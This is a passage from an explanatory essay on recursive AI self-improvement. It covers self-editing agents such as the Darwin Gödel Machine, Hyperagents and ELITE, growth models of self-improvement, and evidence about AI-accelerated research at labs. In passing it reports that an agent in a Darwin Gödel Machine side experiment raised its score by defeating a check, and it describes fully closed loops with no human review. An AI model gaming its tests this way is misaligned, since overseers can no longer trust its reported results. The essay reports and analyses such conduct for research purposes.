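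Those comparisons all involve a fault that is unusually easy to fix. The small Qwen failed to finish about 90% of its answers, and almost any change that interrupts a loop lets it finish more of them. Even so, of the 352 random changes that Ling and colleagues tried on word problems, only 24 clearly helped and 78 clearly hurt. Larger changes usually did the most damage. Astra's stronger edit, which used a direction Astra had measured in the model's activity, worked far better than any of them, and the random program could not have produced it.

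Random search is also a weak competitor to gradient descent, because each test shows only whether the score went up or down, while gradient descent gets a direction for every weight from one batch of examples. A model that chooses its own weight edits has to know something useful about the weights to compete with gradient descent, and so far such models have at best roughly matched fine-tuning. To make a network more capable, a language model will usually do better to write good training data or better training code and leave the weights to gradient descent.

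The reply is therefore largely right about capability, but it is weaker where nobody has a good measurement. Standard tests missed the harm that a single false fact did to Sutradhar and Roger's models, and a search guided by such tests would miss it too. When the small Qwen was given its weights in random order, more than 40% of the rounds in which it kept an edit lowered its accuracy on other problems of the same kind. An editor that understood the weights could predict some of these effects before making the change.

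That suggests what would count as a network improving its weights by design. Suppose a model examines its own weights and finds a reason it does badly on a certain kind of geometry problem. Before running any test, it specifies which weights it will change and predicts how much its score will rise and which other abilities will stay the same. The predictions hold on new problems, and the gain doesn't come from finishing answers that used to run out of tokens. Random search with the same tools and number of tests does clearly worse, as does fine-tuning with the same computing power. Ling and colleagues recommend the comparison with random search, and they recommend reporting runs chosen in advance so that a few lucky runs aren't presented as typical.

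Such a result would show deliberate self-modification but not recursion. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes recursion from steady gains at a task. To show recursion, the edited model would have to edit itself again and do it better than the original model could with the same number of tests. Fan and colleagues list further rounds of this kind as future work. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, the edited model did the editing but was no better at it than before.

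## Do agents get better by editing their own code?

An agent is a language model whose scaffold lets it use tools and work in repeated steps. Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds are the working systems most similar to seed AI, because they can read what they change and change it with the same programming skill they use for other work.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In 2023 Eric Zelikman and three colleagues built an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer. It began with a short program called an improver. The improver took another program and a way to score it, prompted a language model for several better versions, and returned the highest-scoring one. Since the improver was also a program, the researchers could run it on itself. They scored each new improver by how well it improved other programs, which comes close to what Yudkowsky meant by strong self-improvement.

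With GPT-4, the rewritten improvers did better than the original. GPT-4 had added well-known search methods to them, such as genetic algorithms, which vary and combine the best candidates found so far. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same procedure made the improver worse on average. This fits Yudkowsky's 2002 warning that self-improvement helps only once a system has some intelligence to apply.

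*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), a later paper on scaffolds for small models, reports that extra tests and extra rounds helped only when the model doing the editing could work out why the agent was failing. Agents running on less capable models were also harder to improve.

Some agents change themselves while they are running. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program in memory, and Live-SWE-Agent, which makes itself new tools while fixing software.

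### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proven to help. For example, a tool for running tests sounds useful to a coding agent, but whether it helps depends on the task and on what the model learned in training, and a tool built for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Researchers can test any change, but the result covers only the tasks they tried, so it is weaker than a valid proof, which covers every situation its axioms describe.

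The first agent was deliberately simple. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could show or overwrite a whole file but not part of one. The system then repeated these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the original agent.
2. Have another model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and describe one general improvement.
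3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the best agents go on to 200 tasks in total.
5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it did worse than its parent.

The choice of parent is partly random. If an agent solves a fraction *a* of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

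1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system picks it almost three times as often. This keeps the system from always picking the highest-scoring agent.

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on it had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%, about the same as the score of the best hand-designed open-source agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

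The changes were mostly sensible engineering. The agents gave themselves a tool that could show selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best. The final SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only agents that outscored their parents would not have produced it.

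### What the comparison runs show

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature removed. The Polyglot figures here come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search, so the gain looks larger than it does on the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
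| The system always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the closest to a direct test of the seed-AI claim. In that version the original agent makes every change, so the agents improve but the improver doesn't, which makes it weak self-improvement. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, and letting the improved agents make the changes added another 11. It also left more of the new agents able to edit code, 51.3% compared with 32.5% when the original agent did all the editing.

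Editing by improved agents seems to help, but the archive mattered more. Without it, one bad change leaves an agent that is worse at making the next change, and the system can't return to an earlier agent. The version without an archive is also the closest to Yudkowsky's picture of a single mind that rewrites itself, and it gained almost nothing. He would presumably say that his seed AI would understand its changes well enough not to need so many saved copies.

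These comparisons did not give each version equal resources. The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while each run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its ten-point lead there, but the SWE-bench result comes from a single run.

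The starting agent was also unusually poor. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the original scaffold, it scored 19.0%, no better than the older model. In the evolved scaffold it scored 59.5%. Much of the gain evidently came from removing limits the original scaffold had placed on the models. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini helped other models much less, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score there from 35.6% to 36.8%.

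### Letting the agent change how it makes changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its test tasks being programming tasks, because an agent that gets better at them also gets better at changing its own code. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its code. The second model also proposes changes by following fixed instructions that people wrote for coding agents.

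In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this part editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the task agent's code and its own. The meta agent starts with access to the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left, and it decides what to change.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers then had them learn two other jobs in the same run, one of which was predicting whether conferences had accepted particular AI papers. Median accuracy on new papers rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing reviewing agent. But the first agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, and guessing at random would get about 50%, so judgment improved by much less than 71 points.

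The other job was to write a reward function, the rule that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. The agents practiced writing rules for walking forward, then had to write one, without further practice, that would get the robot's body as high as possible. The best agents nearly always wrote rules that made the robot jump, while agents from other versions of the system often wrote rules that only made it stand tall. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a standard rule that simply rewards height.

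When the original meta agent made all the changes, the median scores were 0% on papers and 0.213 on robots. The hyperagents roughly matched a Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions people had rewritten for these jobs. That machine reached 59% and 0.348, and its difference from the hyperagents was not statistically significant.

The researchers also tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements in general. The new task was grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each meta agent could change the task agent for 50 rounds but could not change itself. The original meta agent got a median score of 0%. Meta agents from the earlier runs got 63%, and 62% when they started from the original task agent. Moving only the task agents to the new job gave 10%, so nearly all the benefit came from the code that makes changes.

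The meta agents had built a program for tracking scores and a memory for storing lessons. In one entry, an agent noted that its 55th version judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, that the 64th was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. When a change went too far and the agent accepted 94% of papers, it recorded the error and corrected it.

This is strong self-improvement on a small scale, because the system changed its own method of improvement and the new method worked better on a job it had not practiced. The original meta agent was easy to beat, though, since the first grading agent again failed because of its output format. Earlier experience clearly saved time, but after all the meta agents had kept changing for 200 rounds, those with it reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

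### Why a higher score can mislead

These systems choose which agents to develop by their test scores, and a search through many agents tends to find lucky ones. Suppose that 80 agents each have a 40% chance of solving any task. If each tries 60 tasks, and luck on one task is independent of luck on the others, the best agent will score about 55%. Reporting that score as a 15-point gain would be wrong, because no agent has improved. If the winner were tested again on fresh tasks, it would score about 40%.

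An agent can also get better at the particular tests without getting better at the job. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks the signals that guide such systems from most to least reliable: proof checkers, running code against tests, the judgment of other models, and a model's own confidence. But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and any fixed set of tests eventually rewards the wrong thing. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent raised its score by defeating a check, much as one of Eurisko's heuristics had.

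The usual remedy is to keep some tasks out of the search and use them only at the end. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also improved on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%, so it had learned something general. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports a later run of the system with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 60 tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The agent's score on those tasks rose from 60.0% to 86.7%, but its score fell from 64.0% to 63.3% on tasks from the older SWE-bench and from 64.0% to 62.7% on Polyglot.

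Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, developed ELITE, a method that doesn't use task scores while the agent is evolving. In each round, a model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent, and simple checks remove any version that doesn't run. The model then reads the surviving versions, decides which of their changes would work together, and writes those into one new agent. In one case, it combined a change that let the agent read a command's full output with another that showed whether the command had failed.

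ELITE reached 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it also rose to 73.3% on the older SWE-bench and 69.3% on Polyglot. A run took about 5 hours and $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the researchers tested the seven versions in each round and kept the highest scorer, ELITE reached 91.7% on the practice tasks but only 70.0% and 62.0% on the other two benchmarks. This suggests some fitting to the practice tasks, though it comes from one run.

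Choosing changes by reading code is closer to Yudkowsky's idea than keeping whatever scores well. It also worked with a single line of descent and no archive. But the model could not reliably tell a good change from a bad one. In one run the researchers examined afterward, two of the five accepted updates lowered the agent's score. Without the simple checks, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

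The method can also improve a scaffold that people already use, not just a crude one. Starting from mini-swe-agent and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, ELITE raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 71.7% to 83.3%. The other two scores rose by 8 and 6 points.

### Editing the scaffold or simply trying again

Searching for a better scaffold takes many attempts at many tasks. The agent could instead use the same computing power to try each task several times. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on any attempt, and a test can recognize a correct answer, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). To match that with a single attempt, a new scaffold would have to raise the agent's success rate from 30% to 83%.

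Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, noting that earlier studies had not. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. Every method started with the same scaffold and had a budget of five rounds. The figures are averages over three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

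| Method | No tests available | Tests available |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, then choose one | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Revise one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Revise the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Separate attempts scored highest in both columns. Revising one scaffold for all tasks hardly helped even with tests, and without them it lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. The researchers suspect that a model relying only on its own judgment can build on its early mistakes.

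The right-hand column favors repeated attempts because it assumes a test that recognizes the right answer, and such tests are seldom available outside a benchmark. But revising the scaffold didn't win in the left-hand column either, which uses no such test. A better argument for revising the scaffold is that an improved one can be reused. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* compares extra attempts to operating costs, which recur with every task, and a better procedure to a capital investment. A scaffold that took $1,000 to find could be cheap if it helped with a million later tasks.

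This reply works only if the improvement carries over to later tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that it did so only to a limited extent. Improvements don't always carry over to other models either. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tested twelve combinations of a model and the coding tool it used to revise scaffolds. In all twelve, the gain was smaller on two models that were not used in the search. The largest gain, 0.67 on the benchmark's scale, fell to 0.17 on one of them and 0.46 on the other. Models also seem to be poor at writing reusable instructions for agents. On a benchmark cited in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, instructions written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models gave no measurable gain.

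Scaffold changes look more useful when an agent makes them for the job it is doing. Wang and colleagues found that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, revising the scaffold for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed one by 80% under the same budget. On another set of games the advantage was 11%. These games are hard, have rules the model hasn't seen, and give frequent feedback, so an agent can learn a lot while playing. *BOXBOX* (2026) similarly reports that on long jobs where agents try to make programs run faster, scaffold changes made during the job reliably helped, but those prepared in advance did not.

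Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, also got good results from changes made for one task at a time. Their scaffold is a written plan that assigns roles to several agents and specifies what they tell each other. After each attempt, one model compares the result with the previous one, and another model revises the plan. On 30 invented research tasks, a few revisions worked better than letting the model reason for much longer, and cost up to 60% less. But language models both guided the revisions and judged the results, so some of the gain may come from fitting the plan to what such models rate highly.

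The evidence so far favors having agents adapt their tools to a long and unfamiliar job over searching for one scaffold that is better at everything. The main exception is ELITE, whose changes carried over to other benchmarks. But Ren and colleagues compared it with other ways of changing a scaffold, and the result might look different compared with spending the same amount of money on repeated attempts.

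### What counts as the self?

In nearly all of these systems, the model's weights stay fixed and people choose the goal. Researchers disagree about whether such a system improves itself.

Zelikman and his colleagues wrote that the Self-Taught Optimizer was not full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changed. Yudkowsky's remark about the engineer with a better text editor supports the same view. The remark also fits the Darwin Gödel Machine, since one of that system's main achievements was a better text editor.

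The later experiment with DeepSeek strengthens this objection. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 64.0% on SWE-bench tasks in the same simple scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine had started from. The original system reached 50.0% after two weeks of changing itself, although it was tested on a different selection of tasks. Replacing the model helped more than the 80 rounds of self-modification did, and the agent had no part in producing the new model.

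On the other hand, a language model without a scaffold can't open a file or run a test. Liu and colleagues define an agent as the model and its scaffold together, with the tasks and surroundings as its environment. On this definition, an agent that rewrites its scaffold has changed part of itself. The best support for this view comes from Hyperagents, where the model stayed the same but the revised meta agents could improve a grading program and the original ones could not. Some of the ability to improve was therefore in the part the system had rewritten. The memory that the meta agents built for themselves is also more like Yudkowsky's example of an AI that improves its own memory than like a text editor.

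In *Dalek*, Xie (2026) proposes a test that does not depend on the weights. Xie argues that improvement counts as a machine's own only if the machine contains the rules for making its successor, can revise them, and passes them on. If an outside program does the installing and copying, the ability to build successors belongs to that program. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets this condition only partly, because its agents can't change the program that keeps the archive and chooses parents. Hyperagents comes closer, but in its main experiments people still fixed the tests and the method for choosing parents.

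The objection about goals seems weaker. People also choose the utility function of a Gödel machine, and in Yudkowsky's design, programmers would have given a young seed AI its measures of success. There is also good reason to keep the tests out of the agent's reach, as Lenat found when he had to lock part of Eurisko.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one asks which parts of a system changed and whether those changes make later ones better. The best of these agents changed their scaffolds, and the new scaffolds made later changes better, at least for a while. The agents did not change the underlying model, which limits what any scaffold can do. They therefore fall short of what Yudkowsky meant by a seed AI, which was supposed to be able to change every part of itself that mattered to its intelligence.

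### How few systems close the loop

Chen, Wang and Qu's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 partly by who approves a change. In the first group, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal such as a test score decides while people check the results. In the third, the system makes, judges and adopts its changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall in the second group, and the third is sparse for every kind of improvement. Zhang and her colleagues chose the benchmarks for the Darwin Gödel Machine and monitored its changes, so it did not improve itself entirely without people.

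Systems that also rewrite their own definition of "better" are especially rare. One, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, changes its tests along with its agents, on the theory that a fixed test stops being useful as the agents improve. The survey leaves open whether such a system escapes the problem of judging itself or only moves it elsewhere.

The survey is incomplete because AI companies, which probably have the most advanced systems, don't publish all of their work. The most complete closed loop in the survey, a system called A-Evolve-Training, went beyond scaffolds and ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks, without human help, it proposed changes to the data and the training method, started the training runs, and used the results to choose which changes to keep. After four rounds it scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, which put it eighth out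 of roughly 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87.

Partway through, the system detected that its internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on the outside test stayed the same. It began to treat a high internal score as a possible warning sign and changed how it searched. Eurisko had relied on Lenat to notice such problems. People still chose this system's goal and the range of changes it could try.

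## Do self-improvements build on each other or run out?

Self-improvement can be a machine's main route to intelligence only if its gains keep leading to further gains. Eurisko stalled without Lenat's help, and the agents that rewrite their own scaffolds have so far improved only over short runs. Whether a more capable system would keep improving depends on how much each gain increases its ability to improve itself and how much harder the next gain is to find.

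### Growth that feeds on itself

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky began with an improver that stays the same. Suppose a fixed team of engineers works on a program. The quality of the program, *y*, then depends on how long they have worked on it, *t*:

*y* = *f*(*t*)

Now suppose the program takes over the engineers' job. How fast it improves then depends on how good it already is:

d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*)

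The left side is the rate at which *y* changes. Moving the same *f* from the first equation to the second can greatly change the outcome. If the team improves the program by the same amount each year, then *y* = *t*. A self-improver with the same *f* has d*y*/d*t* = *y*, so it grows exponentially. After ten years the team's program scores 10, while a self-improver that started at 1 scores about 22,000.

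Other choices of *f* give other kinds of growth. The table shows how long each of the first three doublings takes for a self-improver that starts at 1.

| Rate of improvement | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*y* | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years |
| *y* | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years |
| *y*² | 0.50 years | 0.25 years | 0.13 years |

In the last row, the doubling time shrinks so fast that *y* becomes infinite after exactly one year. No machine could do that, and Yudkowsky warned that such equations don't describe a real AI. He used them to show how sensitive a process becomes when its output feeds back into it. He concluded that a self-improver should either stall or accelerate sharply, because a gradual rise would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

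The table only partly supports this. Doubling at a steady pace does require the exact rule in the middle row. But the machine in the first row keeps improving without taking off. Each doubling takes longer than the last, yet after ten years the machine is 36 times as good as when it started. A wide range of rules produces this kind of growth.

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the shape of its growth also depends on the scale used to measure it. The exponential growth in the middle row would look like a straight line on a scale that measured the logarithm of *y* instead of *y*. A benchmark index could therefore rise steadily while the ability behind it grows exponentially, or the other way around.

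### Counting the gains

A simpler version of the argument counts improvements. Suppose a machine finds one improvement, and each improvement enables it to find *r* more on average. If *r* is below 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5 the total is 2, so improvement levels off at twice the first gain. With *r* = 0.9 the total is 10, and when *r* is 1 or more the total has no limit. Small differences in *r* matter most near 1. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20.

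Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in it led on average to 1.0006 more, so the reaction doubled about every two minutes. It grew that fast because each round took a fraction of a second. If a machine has an *r* of 1.01 and needs a year for each round, its yearly gains take about 70 years to double. Gains can therefore grow slowly even if they grow without limit. Each round also takes longer for a network that needs months of retraining than for a program that can install a change at once.

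The value of *r* can also change between rounds. Suppose it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each round because the best ideas get used up. The gains per round are then 1, 1.2, 1.32, 1.32, 1.19, 0.95 and so on down to zero, for a total of about 8.4. Someone who saw only the first three gains might expect the acceleration to continue.

### Why the gains might run out

Hanson expected something like that falling *r*, because people usually make the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. He also pointed out that people have always used tools to make better tools. In the post that opens his book with Yudkowsky, he describes "storms" in which a set of tools improves together unusually fast. Such storms usually run out quickly, and he thought that no more than three in human history had lasted long enough to change the world economy's growth rate much. Yudkowsky commented that a plan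 for another would have to be on the scale of the invention of human brains, and that even farming was too low a standard.

He replied that the point about easy gains assumes an improver that doesn't change. If ideas become 20% harder to find with each generation of machines, a fixed improver slows down, but one that gets 30% better at finding them each generation speeds up. He thought human evolution was evidence that the difficulty needn't rise very steeply, since natural selection did not need longer and longer periods for each step from apelike ancestors to people. This is suggestive, but part of what separates people from other apes is language and accumulated knowledge, which selection didn't have to build into each brain.

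Hanson also argued that progress has to be slow because a mind consists of a very large number of details that have to fit together, so no single change helps much and many changes break something else. Lenat's experience with large programs fits this view. But small improvements can multiply. Twenty changes that each speed up a program by 15% make it about 16 times as fast, and contestants cut nanoGPT's training time from 45 minutes to under three by accumulating changes. So even if Hanson is right about the details, progress may not have to be slow, provided that a machine can find and test them quickly.

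In *Self-Improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall examined an older form of this dispute, over whether a mind can improve itself without limit. Critics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy", and attempts to build a self-improving system had failed for half a century. Optimists replied that such a system was possible and would lead to exponential growth.

The failures of those early systems are weaker evidence than they once were, because the systems had very little intelligence to apply to themselves. The suspicion that a mind can't produce anything cleverer than itself is also weaker than it sounds, because a machine can try things and learn from the results, as scientists do, instead of working out every improvement by thought alone. But experiments take time and computing power, which may set a practical limit even if there is no limit in principle.

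### Whether computing power sets the pace

Forethought argues that soon after AI systems can do all the work of AI research, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. It uses an economic model to compare the feedback loop from better automated researchers with the forces that slow progress. The automated researchers would still have to share the available chips.

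Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Progress in software is proportional to

labor^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

With a hundred times as much research labor and the same chips, progress is only about 13 times as fast. Even that assumes extra thought can always replace some experiments. If every idea instead needs its own long training run, most of the new researchers will have to wait for chips to become available.

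But a good researcher needs fewer experiments, and a good programmer gets more out of each chip, so better AI could loosen the limit that slows it down. Experts disagree about which effect is stronger. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that participants disagreed about how likely automated research was to cause major strategic surprise.

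### AlphaEvolve and the models it runs on

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is an early example of a system that helped improve the models behind it. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and a search routine uses the promising versions as starting points for more. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's training, which made that piece of code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule for data centers that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing power.

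This closes a loop, because faster training helps produce the next Gemini, which can then run the next AlphaEvolve. But if Google spends the saved 1% on more training, the next model will be only very slightly better at proposing code, and *r* for this change is probably close to zero. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each turn of the loop took months. People also chose which programs to optimize, wrote the tests and trained the next model.

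### How much research AI does in the laboratories

The leading companies now use language models in most parts of their research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their value.

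In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the best model as without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate what eight times as much code means for research as a whole. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he used implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

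Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small network and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

In another project, agents had to find a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. A self-improvement loop depends on gains that do carry over, because the model that makes the next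 improvement is full-size.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. Experiments per researcher reached a record, though OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown too.

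People who still do part of the research can limit its speed. If they have to do 10% of the work at their old pace, research can't become more than ten times as fast, however good the AI gets at the other 90%. Anthropic expects human review to become such a bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. A system that improved itself without help wouldn't have this limit, but it would have to choose its own research directions, which AI companies still rely on people to do.

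### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders usually have to rely on what companies report about themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a partial exception, because METR staff examined the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they reviewed the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

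Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimates, which are based mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyze the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because the index underrated Anthropic's older models, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

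Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise it. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the ground that it could help other developers. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating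 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders most need that analysis to judge whether the gains are about to run out.

The public data count against the explanation that a single exceptional model, Mythos Preview, caused a one-time jump. Anthropic's own technical reports had suggested this explanation, according to Zinner (2026) in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone can be made to fit it, but the unreleased ones can't, because they continue the faster trend.

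Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers must be getting if AI really has doubled the pace. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
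2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she puts the necessary increase in labor at around 10 times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but it is close to the 12-fold increase that Anthropic staff informally report. If it is right, returns are already diminishing severely, because ten times the labor yields only twice the progress. But with returns diminishing this severely, a pace that stays at twice the old one would be a sign that AI's contribution is still growing. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and a simple extrapolation on that assumption leads to superintelligence within a year.

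Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, separate from the compute that trains the final models. In Greenblatt's model, quadrupling labor alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labor and experimental compute makes it 4 times as fast. Once Tadepalli counts the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. His accounting is more relevant to claims about self-improvement, because a program can't buy chips or build power stations by rewriting its code. One could still argue that AI deserves some of the credit for the extra compute, since the company bought the chips because AI had made them more useful.

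### Anthropic's statement on its threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company can reach it by observing or expecting two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration. The last condition makes the threshold partly a test of whether improvements compound.

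According to Zinner, Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on how its current models had performed. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

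The two statements are compatible, since one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. It is also reasonable to rely on expectations, because benchmark scores show faster research only after it has happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the line with its July models, and Zinner reports that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied an acceleration of 1.97. Still, most researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the company hadn't crossed the line.

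A company's forecast about its own products is much weaker evidence than a measurement, and the filing doesn't give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Even if the forecast is right, the company as a whole is still doing the improving.

### How well models choose experiments

TasteVal comes closer to isolating what a model contributes by itself. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results but can't write the code. A second model, the same in every run, carries out the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip, using up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

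The main measure compares how much computing time the best expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' figure doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled every 3 months since then.

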